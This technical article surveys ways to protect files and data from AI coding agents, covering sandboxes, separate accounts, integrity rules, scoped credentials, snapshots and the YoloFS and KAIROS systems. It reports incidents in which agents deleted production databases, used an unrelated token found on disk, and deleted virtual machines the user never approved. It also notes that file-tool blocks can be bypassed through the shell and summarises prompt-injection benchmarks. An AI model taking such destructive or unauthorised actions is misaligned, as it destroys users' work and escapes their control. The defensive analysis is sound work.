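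How strong the objection is depends on the project. Someone who writes Python with a few packages may need one or two extra folders. Someone whose tests start containers and connect to local databases would have to exempt so many commands that the sandbox covered little of the agent's work. For that person, moving the whole development environment behind a boundary makes more sense than restricting each command. (Zhong and colleagues propose a filesystem that holds changes for review, a different kind of solution.)

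### A separate account

The oldest boundary of this kind is a second user account. The agent gets its own user ID, so the ordinary permission bits can be set to give it different access from Anna's.

On Linux, she might create the account `anna-agent`, without the right to use `sudo`, and put the project in `/srv/site`, where both accounts can write. In the agent's shell, `~` means `/home/anna-agent`, so the command from the December 2025 accident would empty the agent's own home directory but leave the project intact, because it is no longer inside a home directory. If the agent tried to delete `/home/anna` by its full path, the kernel would block the deletion because the files belong to another account. The agent couldn't change their permission bits either.

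Using the account takes some effort every day. Files the agent creates belong to `anna-agent`, so Anna's editor can't save changes to them unless she sets up a shared group correctly. The agent needs its own settings, its own copy of some tools and its own key for the Git server. Anna has to share or copy anything else she wants it to read.

#### Codex's accounts on Windows

OpenAI uses separate accounts for Codex on Windows. Wiesen, who worked on the design, first considered Windows' existing controls. AppContainer, the sandbox for Windows apps, suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's needs aren't. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable desktop, but it would cut the agent off from the user's real project and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. Integrity levels would have required labeling the project as low integrity, which would have let every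 other low-integrity program on the computer write to it too.

Wiesen's team instead used a write-restricted token. For each attempt to write, Windows makes two checks, and both must succeed:

$$\text{write allowed} = \text{ACL}(\text{account}) \wedge \text{ACL}(\text{restricted list})$$

The first check is the normal one for the account. The second requires the file's access control list to also grant access to at least one identity on a short list attached to the token. That list contains an identity created only for the sandbox, to which Codex gives write access in the project. It also contains "Everyone", so the agent can still write to folders that any user may change.

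In the first version, commands ran under the user's own account with this token. The token could limit file access but not network access, because Windows Firewall can't apply a rule to a restricted token. The current version therefore creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and the firewall blocks network access for the first. Creating them requires administrator approval once.

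This sandbox should stop a mistake like the Cursor drive deletions. A misquoted `rmdir` that started at the top of drive C could delete files in the project but not in Anna's Documents folder. A second drive should also be safe in most cases, since Windows usually gives access to logged-in users and not to "Everyone".

The accounts hide very little from the agent, however. Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile, but many development tools need to read it, so Codex's setup grants that access back. Installing a sandbox can also damage a working computer. Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* collects complaints about an early release. Users found that the new accounts could read everything under `C:\Users`, and that the extra permissions remained after they uninstalled Codex. SSH stopped working for some of them because it rejects private keys that other accounts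 can read.

#### Microsoft's agent accounts

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview feature that gives each agent its own account and a separate session with its own desktop. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on.

An agent can ask for read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Anna can always allow this, never allow it, or have Windows ask each time. If she allows it, a mistaken command to delete her home folder could empty the six folders where most people keep their personal files, leaving mainly application settings and hidden folders. The choice covers all six folders, so she can't share Downloads and keep Documents closed.

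In June 2026, Microsoft announced a more flexible system, Microsoft Execution Containers, in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). A developer specifies what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits. The preview can isolate single processes and whole sessions under separate accounts, and Microsoft plans to add small virtual machines. GitHub (2026) announced the same day that Copilot's local sandbox uses this technology.

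The early versions have had faults. GitHub warns that on Windows installations without recent updates, PowerShell may start in the sandbox with the top of the drive, `C:\`, as its current folder. A command to delete everything in the current folder would then start there. The sandbox should refuse most of those deletions, but anyone who responded to the errors by running the command outside the sandbox would lose that protection.

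### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives the agent a separate file tree, with its own system programs and home directory, but shares the kernel of Anna's real computer. A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel. In both, Anna decides which parts of her real computer to connect.

| | Separate account | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Files whose permissions exclude other users | All files that she doesn't mount | All files that she doesn't share, and the host's kernel |
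| What she must share back | The project and some settings | The project, credentials and perhaps package caches | The same, through a shared folder or a copy |
| Cost in daily use | Mixed file ownership and a second set of settings | An image to build and update; desktop programs are awkward | Memory, disk space and a second system to maintain |
| Home deletion by the agent | Empties the agent's home | Empties the container's home | Empties the virtual machine's home |

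The last row applies when she keeps the shared project outside the agent's home directory. If she mounts her entire home directory to save time, a container or virtual machine adds no protection for that directory.

Anthropic rates the setup effort as low for its command sandbox, medium or higher for a container, and high for a virtual machine. But a container or virtual machine encloses the harness's file tools as well as its shell commands. Anthropic advises people who turn off permission prompts to always use a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start as root with those prompts turned off.

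Some products do the setup for the user. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, according to Willison. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in a small virtual machine. By default, the agent works directly on the project directory, so it can change or delete any file there, and the changes appear on Anna's disk at once. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises users to review the agent's changes as they would a stranger's contribution.

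An agent can also work on a copy of the project. In a cloud session, Claude Code works on a clone of the repository in a virtual machine that Anthropic runs. If the agent deletes the project's files there, Anna still has her own files, including any changes she never uploaded.

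## Mistakes that an access rule cannot recognise

A sandbox can keep an agent out of Anna's Documents folder, but it has to let the agent change the project and, for many tasks, use the network. That access is enough for the two remaining standard mistakes to happen. In a project overwrite, the agent destroys unsaved or uncommitted work in the folder it is supposed to edit. In a remote deletion, it uses one of Anna's credentials to destroy data on another machine.

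### Two identical deletions

Suppose Anna's project contains `parser.py`, which she wrote this morning and hasn't committed to Git. She may decide that the file was a bad idea and ask the agent to remove it. Or she may ask the agent to remove unused code, and it deletes `parser.py` because no other file refers to it yet.

| | Deletion she wants | Deletion she regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Remove `parser.py` | Remove unused code |
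| Subject | `rm`, with Anna's user ID and the agent's label | The same |
| Object | `/home/anna/site/parser.py` | The same |
| System call | `unlinkat` | The same |

A correct operation and a mistaken one can differ only in what the user requested. The kernel never receives that request, so any rule that permits the work also permits the error. Access rules also can't distinguish a good edit from one that replaces a file's contents with a placeholder stub. In both cases, the program typically opens the file with a flag that empties it, then writes the new contents. The edits differ only in the bytes written, which access rules don't examine.

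A policy can do a little better by recording who created each file. Under SELinux, a `type_transition` rule could give a separate type to everything the agent creates, and the policy could let the agent delete files of that type but not Anna's. That should have prevented the accident in which a user asked Copilot to delete the files Copilot had created and it deleted all the project's code. But Git and many editors save a change by replacing the old file with a new one, which requires permission to delete the old one, so the agent would fail at much of its ordinary work. If the policy let the agent write to Anna's files directly, the agent could still erase their contents.

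### Clark and Wilson's rules

Banks and shops had this problem long before AI agents existed, because their staff have to be able to change the accounts. Clark and Wilson took these businesses' practices as a model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which argues that a lattice of levels, as in Bell–LaPadula and Biba, is not enough to protect integrity, because it restricts who may change the data but doesn't check whether the change makes sense.

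Their model relies mainly on well-formed transactions and separation of duties. A well-formed transaction is a fixed procedure that takes data from one valid state to another, such as a transfer that debits one account and credits another by the same amount. Separation of duties divides a task between people. *Commercial Security*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a company that lets nobody both enter new stock and check it out, because someone who did both could adjust both records. Dividing the task catches slips as well as fraud, and Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, calls preventing "fraud and errors" the dominant security issue in commercial organisations.

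The table puts the main rules in plain words and applies them to an agent.

| Clark and Wilson's rule | For an agent editing a project |
|---|---|
| A checking procedure confirms that the protected data are valid | The project builds and passes its tests |
| Only certified procedures may change the data, and each must leave them valid | The agent can't write files directly; it submits edits to a program that checks and applies them |
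| The system lists which user may run which procedure on which data | The agent may edit source files but not delete them |
| The list separates duties | The agent proposes a deletion, and Anna carries it out |
| A procedure rejects unchecked input or converts it to valid data | The program refuses an edit based on an out-of-date copy of the file |
| Every procedure adds enough to a log to reconstruct what it did | The agent can't alter the record of its edits |
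| Only whoever certifies a procedure may change its entry in the list, and that person may not run it | The agent can't change the tests or the rules |

Anna would break the last rule herself, because on her own laptop she both approves the procedures and uses them.

The `passwd` program is a small example of such a procedure, because SELinux can stop other programs from writing to the password file. Mandatory access control can therefore force changes to a file to go through a chosen program, which is what Clark and Wilson's scheme requires of an operating system. Someone still has to check that the program makes those changes correctly.

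Coding agents mostly lack this arrangement, since a shell can run almost any program on almost any file. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and judged 65 to be missing, including transactions and tamper-proof logs. They ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that a write blocked by the harness's file tool can still be made through the shell. Even if the file tool is a sound procedure in Clark and Wilson's terms, the agent does not have to use it.

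eWeek reports that in an incident inside OpenAI, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and force-deleted coding workspaces that may have contained uncommitted work. With the list of users, procedures and data, the system could have attached the approval to the three names, and the procedure would then have rejected any others.

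These rules would help Anna less with `parser.py`. No other file uses it yet, so the project still passes its tests after the deletion. Her own review is the only check left, and she may approve a long list of deletions without reading it. Her thesis has no test suite.

### A cloud request in the local kernel

Remote deletion leaves the local kernel with even less to check. Suppose an agent deletes a volume, a virtual disk that a cloud company runs for Anna:

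1. The agent reads a file that holds an access token, a long password for programs. Anna owns the file, so the permission bits allow this.
2. The shell starts `curl`, a program that sends web requests, under Anna's user ID.
3. `curl` asks the kernel for a connection to the company's server. A firewall or a mandatory policy can refuse, depending on the program, the address or the port.
4. `curl` encrypts the request in its own memory and hands the result to the kernel, which sends it.
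5. The server decrypts the request, checks the token and deletes the volume.

A harmless request to list Anna's volumes would use the same system calls and go to the same server. In step 4 the kernel handles only encrypted bytes, so it can't distinguish the two requests. The kernel does copy `curl`'s arguments when it starts the program, and these may include the word "delete", but SELinux and AppArmor rules don't examine arguments. An agent that sends the request from a Python script also passes no such text to the kernel.

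### The April 2026 deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the service for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send one request, which named the production volume and deleted it in nine seconds.

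Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

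When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence about the cause, but this one describes a mistake that no file permission could have caught.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's post on the request and the token. It adds that Railway recovered all the data after the post. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. The request had also deleted the records of the customer's backups, which made the backups look unavailable.

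Users already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but a deletion made through its API took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days earlier, on 13 April. When the customer asked in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) whether Railway could recover it, an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

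### The databases lost in July 2026

The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database on 13 July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), he had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests, and their cleanup step executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the `users` table and every table that refers to it. The project's setting for the test database contained the address of the live one, so the agent emptied the live tables without searching for stray tokens. Wright (2026), in *Developers Claim OpenAI’s New AI Model is Going Rogue and Deleting Files*, quotes the model's statement that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

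The agent should have checked the address. But a person running the same tests with that setting would presumably have emptied the same tables, so a more careful model is only part of the solution.

Later that month, Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of another developer's website. Antipov (2026) describes the incident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it fix problems by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. Prisma does this using a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the live one. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two were not recreated because the project's outdated instructions for rebuilding the database didn't mention them. The developer recovered most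 of the content from backups and other sources.

`diff` sounds like a command that only reads. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let it through.

Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates. The automation erased the site's network and services, along with a database that held years of course data. Grigorev later restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

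### What local rules can still do

An AppArmor profile or Bubblewrap can stop the agent from reading the file that holds the credential. In the April case, the token was in a file that had nothing to do with the task. A list of forbidden files would have worked only if Crane had remembered to include that file. A sandbox that lets the agent read only the project and the system's tools doesn't require anyone to remember such files, although it fails if the token is inside the project.

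Many programs also take credentials from environment variables. File access rules don't cover these, so the harness has to remove them before it starts a command.

A network rule can block the request even if the agent has the token. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation says the agent runs with network access off by default. The harness still has to contact the model, so the restriction applies to the commands the agent runs. Such a rule would have suited Lemos's case, because tests meant to run locally shouldn't need an outside server. They would have failed with a connection error, which might have helped Lemos discover that the address in the settings was wrong.

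The rule is less useful when the task involves the remote service. If Anna asks an agent to publish her website on Railway, she has to permit connections to Railway. The interface that the April agent used accepts every kind of request at a single address, so she can't permit only the harmless requests by filtering addresses.

### What only the remote service can do

The remote service decrypts the request, so it can check which operation the agent has asked for and on what data. It also runs on a machine that the agent doesn't control. The most direct protection it offers is a credential with fewer rights.

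Abdelwahab lists three kinds of Railway token. The broadest covers everything in an account, the next covers one workspace, and the narrowest covers one project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging. Crane, whose token was the broadest kind, complained that Railway had no scoped tokens at all. Abdelwahab says that the right one existed but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Abdelwahab has a point, because the volume belonged to production and a token for staging alone should have made the request fail. Crane also has a point, because these tokens restrict only where they work, so none of them could have allowed domain changes while forbidding deletion. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, a system for granting access to outside applications.

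PostgreSQL, the database software in both July cases, also has separate permissions for reading a table, adding rows, deleting rows and running `TRUNCATE`. Antipov recommends read-only access by default, a separate database for tests, and manual confirmation before any command that changes the database's structure or deletes data.

Delayed deletion protects data even when a credential grants too much access. After the April incident, the hosting company Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that volume deletions requested by programs would also be delayed by 48 hours, citing an "overeager agent" as one reason. Roboflow, which hosts image-recognition projects, describes a similar change in *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. Deleted items stay in a trash folder for 30 days, and separate permissions control who can delete or restore them. But users can empty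 the trash immediately, so an agent with that right could permanently delete the items while tidying up.

The delay covers only the operations the company built it for. In both July cases, the commands destroyed the contents of the database but not the database itself, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped. The table shows the expected effect of each measure, inferred from the published accounts.

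| Measure | PocketOS, April | Lemos, July | Website database, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide credentials outside the project | Prevents the loss if the token was outside | No help, because the address was in the project's settings | No help, because the developer gave the agent access |
| Block outside connections | Prevents the loss | Prevents the loss | Prevents the loss, but also the work on the live site |
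| Give a narrower credential | Prevents the loss if limited to staging | Prevents the loss if it excludes `TRUNCATE` | Prevents the loss if read-only |
| Delay volume deletion | Makes the loss reversible | No help | No help |

Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to the owner's phone. This is another use of separation of duties, and it would have worked in April if Crane had read the message and noticed that it named production.

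### Mandatory rules for tool calls

The harness has information that neither the kernel nor the remote service has. It holds the user's request, the sequence of earlier actions and the arguments of the next tool call in plain text. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a mandatory access control system that works at the harness level and has a rule language modelled on SELinux's.

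SEAgent gives each tool five labels, which record whether the tool acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trustworthy; and whether its output is private. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a directed graph of how information passes between the user, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it looks for a rule whose pattern matches the graph, trying the most specific rules first. The matching rule determines whether SEAgent allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

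A rule that Anna might write for remote services could look like this:

```
Goal ask
Path agent:$A -> tool:$B
Rule B.object=="EXTERNAL" AND B.action=="WRITE"
     AND B.sensitivity=="HIGH"
```

SEAgent requires the user's approval whenever an agent calls a tool that makes sensitive changes on an outside system. If the user chooses "always allow" once, SEAgent stores a permanent exception for that pattern.

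Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent, configured with rules, against attacks, most of which hide instructions in web pages, messages or stored documents. On the InjecAgent benchmark, 7% to 80% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, depending on the category, and none succeeded against SEAgent. The table gives the results for a second attack benchmark, AgentDojo, and for harmless tasks from API-Bank. IsolateGPT is an earlier defence that puts each tool behind its own language model.

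| Measure | No protection | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Harmless tasks blocked | None | 5.26–18.31% | 0–5.13% |

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent looked something up in Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unverified, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Checking the rules took less than a hundredth of a second on average. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component, which carries information from one request to the next, accuracy on two-tool tasks fell to 50.00%, compared with 74.39% for the unprotected agent.

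#### Attacks and honest mistakes

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation broadly enough to include an honest mistake. If $T_q$ is the smallest set of actions that the user's request $q$ requires, an action $\tau$ is an escalation whenever

$$\tau \notin T_q$$

The April deletion meets this definition, because fixing a credential in staging didn't require deleting a production volume. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody can write down $T_q$ in advance for most requests, so they assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. This assumption excludes honest mistakes from the problem the researchers set out to solve.

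The rules they tested follow from that assumption. Except for one against leaking private data by email, each matches a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. Crane says that in April the agent read a token on the local disk and acted on its own guess. The graph would contain no untrusted source, so none of these rules would match and SEAgent would allow the deletion.

Anna's rule above could catch the deletion only if the agent used a tool made for deleting volumes. The April agent used `curl`, and a general shell tool has one set of labels for every command it runs. If Anna labelled the shell as highly sensitive, she would have to approve every command. SEAgent can also match text in a tool's arguments, but a pattern for `volumeDelete` would not cover `prisma migrate diff` or a test suite with a destructive cleanup step.

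The related research also concentrates on attackers. Pirch and colleagues tested four OpenClaw-type personal agents and found that all of them check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input, so a fault in the agent can also affect the check. Li and colleagues studied coding agents and identified missing protections, but did not build a system to provide them.

Railway tries to limit mistakes by giving AI agents a connection with a fixed set of tools instead of the full programming interface. These tools resemble Clark and Wilson's certified procedures. The user chooses which projects an agent can reach, and the connection uses short-lived tokens that it doesn't leave on the disk. Railway's own assistant also holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection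 in writing that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

The fixed tools also protect Anna only if her agent has no other way to reach Railway. With an old token on her disk and an unrestricted shell, the agent could repeat the April request, although the 48-hour delay would now apply. A sandbox can prevent this by hiding the token and blocking direct connections from the shell, so the agent has to use the tools whose operations Railway has limited.

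## Staged changes, snapshots and backups

An access rule that lets Anna's agent edit her project also lets it delete `parser.py`. She can still get the file back if a copy exists elsewhere, such as in a snapshot, a Git commit or a backup. How much she recovers depends on how old that copy is and whether the agent could delete it too.

### Copy-on-write snapshots

Btrfs on Linux, ZFS on Linux and FreeBSD, and APFS on Macs can make snapshots almost instantly because they use copy-on-write. When a program changes part of a file, the file system writes the new data to a free block and leaves the old block unchanged. It can then reuse the old block, unless a snapshot was made while that block was in use.

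The Eclectic Light Company's *Take control of snapshots* (2026) follows a file of four blocks through an edit and a deletion:

| Step | Blocks in the current file | Blocks the snapshot keeps | Space used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the snapshot | 01, 02, 03, 04 | 01, 02, 03, 04 | 4 blocks |
| Edit the second half | 01, 02, 05, 06 | 01, 02, 03, 04 | 6 blocks |
| Delete the file | None | 01, 02, 03, 04 | 4 blocks |

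After the deletion, Anna can recover the file as it was when she made the snapshot. Her edit is lost because the file system has freed blocks 05 and 06.

A new snapshot takes almost no space but grows as the current files change. A forgotten one on a Mac can reach hundreds of gigabytes. Time Machine, Apple's backup program, therefore deletes its local snapshots after 24 hours, or sooner if the disk is nearly full.

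Anna can open a snapshot like an ordinary folder and copy files out of it. She can also roll back the whole volume, which is nearly instant on a Mac but discards all later snapshots and every change any program has made since. If an agent has deleted one folder, copying it back is safer.

*How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026), a blog post by the programmer AkitaOnRails, argues that an hour-old snapshot would have restored almost everything Matt Shumer lost on a Mac in July 2026. That is right if Time Machine was on. Many Linux machines use the Ext4 file system, which has no such snapshots. Windows can keep earlier versions of files, but AkitaOnRails warns that they rarely cover personal data when someone needs them.

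### What is lost between snapshots

If the file system makes a snapshot every $T$ minutes and a mistake happens at a random moment, Anna loses up to $T$ minutes of work, and $T/2$ on average. With hourly snapshots, she loses half an hour on average and an hour at worst. Snapshots don't include files that she creates and the agent deletes between two snapshots, or text she has typed but not saved.

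She can reduce the loss by taking a snapshot just before she starts the agent. On a Mac, `tmutil localsnapshot` does this. On Linux, Snapper can take one snapshot before a command and another after it, then list the files that changed.

Snapshots can also miss files because of how a disk is divided. Btrfs splits a disk into subvolumes, which look like ordinary folders, and a snapshot of one leaves out any others nested inside it. According to Arch Linux's *btrfs-subvolume*, a nested subvolume appears in the snapshot as an empty folder. Snapper needs a separate configuration for each subvolume, so a computer with hourly snapshots of its system files may have no snapshots of `/home`. The files of a running database can also be inconsistent in a snapshot, according to Arch Linux's *snapper*.

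### Git's blind spots

Git keeps committed versions of a project for as long as its history survives, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it misses files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore. Developers often ignore large data files and files that contain passwords, so these may have no other copy. The agent can also delete the history in `.git` with the rest of the project, though Anna can still download any commits she has sent to a server.

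OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), keeps an undo log of each file operation that the agent performs with the harness's tools. The log misses changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also maintains a second Git repository outside the project and updates it at every step that modifies files. This repository should protect against a project overwrite, including the loss of `.git`, but it would not survive deletion of the home directory, because OpenDev stores it in `~/.opendev`.

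### A snapshot for every command

Taking a snapshot after each of the agent's commands leaves almost no gap between copies, and it no longer has to slow the agent much. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's sandbox after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, the system added 1% to the running time, while full snapshots added 20%. On 16 build and configuration tasks, it added less than 3%, while full snapshots added 59%.

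Someone or something still has to notice the mistake. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot before a risky command, restores it if the command reports an error, and discards it if the command succeeds. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually succeeds, so the system would discard the copy that Anna needs.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentRewind*, which lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier point. It restores both the project's files and the model's conversation, and adds a note about what went wrong. They compared it on 82 long engineering tasks with carrying on without rewinding, starting again with notes, and using a second model as a safety reviewer to reject unsafe actions. AgentRewind completed the most tasks with both models tested. With GPT-5.4, the safety reviewer did markedly worse than carrying on.

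That is good evidence that undoing errors helps agents finish their work. It is weaker evidence that this protects Anna's files, because an agent is unlikely to undo an error it hasn't detected. In most of the cases Zhong and colleagues surveyed, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

### YoloFS

YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, gives both the agent and the user a chance to catch a mistake before it reaches the real files. It runs in the Linux kernel, between the agent's commands and the ordinary filesystem, and covers the whole disk.

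#### Holding changes aside

When the agent opens one of Anna's files to edit it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and lets the agent change the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only records that the path should look empty to the agent. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been made, but the originals stay unchanged on the disk.

At the end of the session, Anna runs `yolo review` to see which files the agent has added, modified, deleted or renamed. She can then apply the changes with `yolo commit`, discard them with `yolo abort`, or leave them for later. The agent cannot apply or discard the changes itself, because the kernel recognises processes on the agent's side and rejects their requests to commit.

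#### Going back one command

By default, YoloFS makes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else without discarding its earlier work. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned states, so the agent can get them back if returning was a mistake.

The snapshots don't slow down later work, because the kernel uses only a map of the current state. A separate journal holds the history, and a program outside the kernel reads it when someone wants to review or restore something.

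#### Asking about unforeseen files

Undo is no help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also controls access. Each path has one of five policies:

| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `write-ask` | Allowed | Asks the user |
| `read-only` | Allowed | Refused |
| `ask` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |

A folder's policy applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When the agent tries to access a path that requires approval, the kernel pauses the process and shows Anna the path, the operation and the process name. She can answer for that request only or save a rule. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS blocks the operation. Unlike Landlock, YoloFS can loosen its rules while a command is running.

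If the agent runs the command from the December 2025 accident under YoloFS's default rules, Anna should see a prompt when `rm` tries to delete something in her home directory outside the project. Even if she clicked "allow", her thesis would stay on the disk until she committed the session.

#### The evaluation

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight.

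In the remaining three, Claude accepted the changes. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took for normal behaviour. In the other two, commands overwrote configuration files, and Claude judged the new contents acceptable. YoloFS still held all these changes, so the user could reject them.

The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. The errors also came from misleading commands, whereas many real accidents begin with the model choosing the wrong target. A model that wrongly classifies `parser.py` as unused will probably approve the deletion when the file appears in the list. Anna would then have to notice the deletion in her own review, possibly among hundreds of legitimate changes.

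The researchers also tested 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder:

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Times the user had to respond, per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved the interruptions for Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Codex needed no more responses than YoloFS, but its sandbox lets the agent change the real project directly.

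YoloFS was within about 2% of Ext4's speed when reading and writing a large file. In a replay of a programmer's work on the Linux kernel, including a full build, YoloFS matched Ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, the standard Linux tool for layering changes over existing files, was 18% slower than YoloFS and failed after about 50 snapshots.

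YoloFS works only on Linux and does not resolve conflicts between sessions. If Anna edits a file while the agent's version is still staged, committing the session could overwrite her edit.

### Holding network requests as well

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, extend the idea of holding changes to the network. Their system runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks each file change and web request that leaves it:

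1. If a rule forbids the action, such as deleting a repository's history, KAIROS refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the action, such as a destination address, come from a trusted source and the data may go there, KAIROS lets it through.
3. KAIROS holds anything else while the agent continues. A language model or a person later compares the action with the user's request and releases or refuses it.

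When KAIROS holds a web request, it gives the agent a stand-in reply. This doesn't work when the agent needs the real reply, for example to read a web page, so KAIROS decides whether to allow those requests before sending them. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request.

Hempel and colleagues evaluated KAIROS against hostile instructions hidden in documents, using simulated tools. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. On more open-ended tasks, holding actions lowered the success rate. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

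These figures don't measure how well KAIROS would catch honest mistakes. If Anna had declared her project a trusted source, KAIROS would probably let the agent delete `parser.py` at once, because the file's name would come from the project. It could have done more against the PocketOS deletion of April 2026. KAIROS decrypts outgoing requests before checking them, so a rule could forbid deleting volumes. Without such a rule, KAIROS would have held requests to any company its policy didn't name, and a reviewer could have refused the deletion.

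### Who can delete the copies

A snapshot doesn't help if the agent deletes it too. The table shows who can delete local snapshots on a typical installation.

| Type of snapshot | An agent with Anna's rights | An agent with root's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Time Machine's local snapshots on a Mac | Probably can | Can |
| Btrfs, writable and stored in her home directory | Can, with `rm -rf` | Can |
| Btrfs, read-only and managed by Snapper | Can't, unless root has given her access to Snapper | Can |
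| ZFS | Can't, unless root has given her the right | Can |

The Mac entry is based on users' reports. In *Can't delete APFS local snapshots*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, several people say that `tmutil thinlocalsnapshots / 999999999999999 4` cleared all their snapshots on macOS Big Sur. The thread shows the command without `sudo`, and the community guide *How to delete the Time Machine's local snapshots* shows its deletion command without `sudo` too. Current versions of macOS may behave differently, but Anna should assume that her agent can delete her snapshots this way.

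An agent could easily run that command while carrying out a reasonable request. If Anna asks it to free disk space, it may delete some large files and find that the free space hasn't changed, because a snapshot still holds their blocks. The usual remedy is to delete the snapshots, but that would remove her last chance of recovering a file the agent had deleted by mistake.

On Btrfs, only root can use the command that deletes a whole snapshot, unless an administrator has changed a setting described in the Btrfs documentation. But snapshots are subvolumes that are writable by default, and since version 4.18 the Linux kernel has let users remove an empty subvolume like an ordinary folder. The mailing-list thread *user_subvol_rm_allowed vs rmdir_subvol* describes how `rm -rf` deletes the files inside a subvolume and then the subvolume itself. Deleting Anna's home directory could therefore destroy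 a writable snapshot she keeps there.

Snapper avoids this by making read-only snapshots and keeping them in a folder that only root can write to. Even `sudo rm -rf` should fail on the files in a read-only snapshot, though root can still delete the snapshot with the proper command. According to Debian, only root may use Snapper by default. An administrator can permit Anna to use it too, but her agent can then run Snapper's delete command.

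A sandbox that restricts only file writing may not close this gap, because Snapper normally passes a user's command to a background service that runs as root, outside the sandbox. If Anna is on the list, the agent may be able to delete a snapshot through that service.

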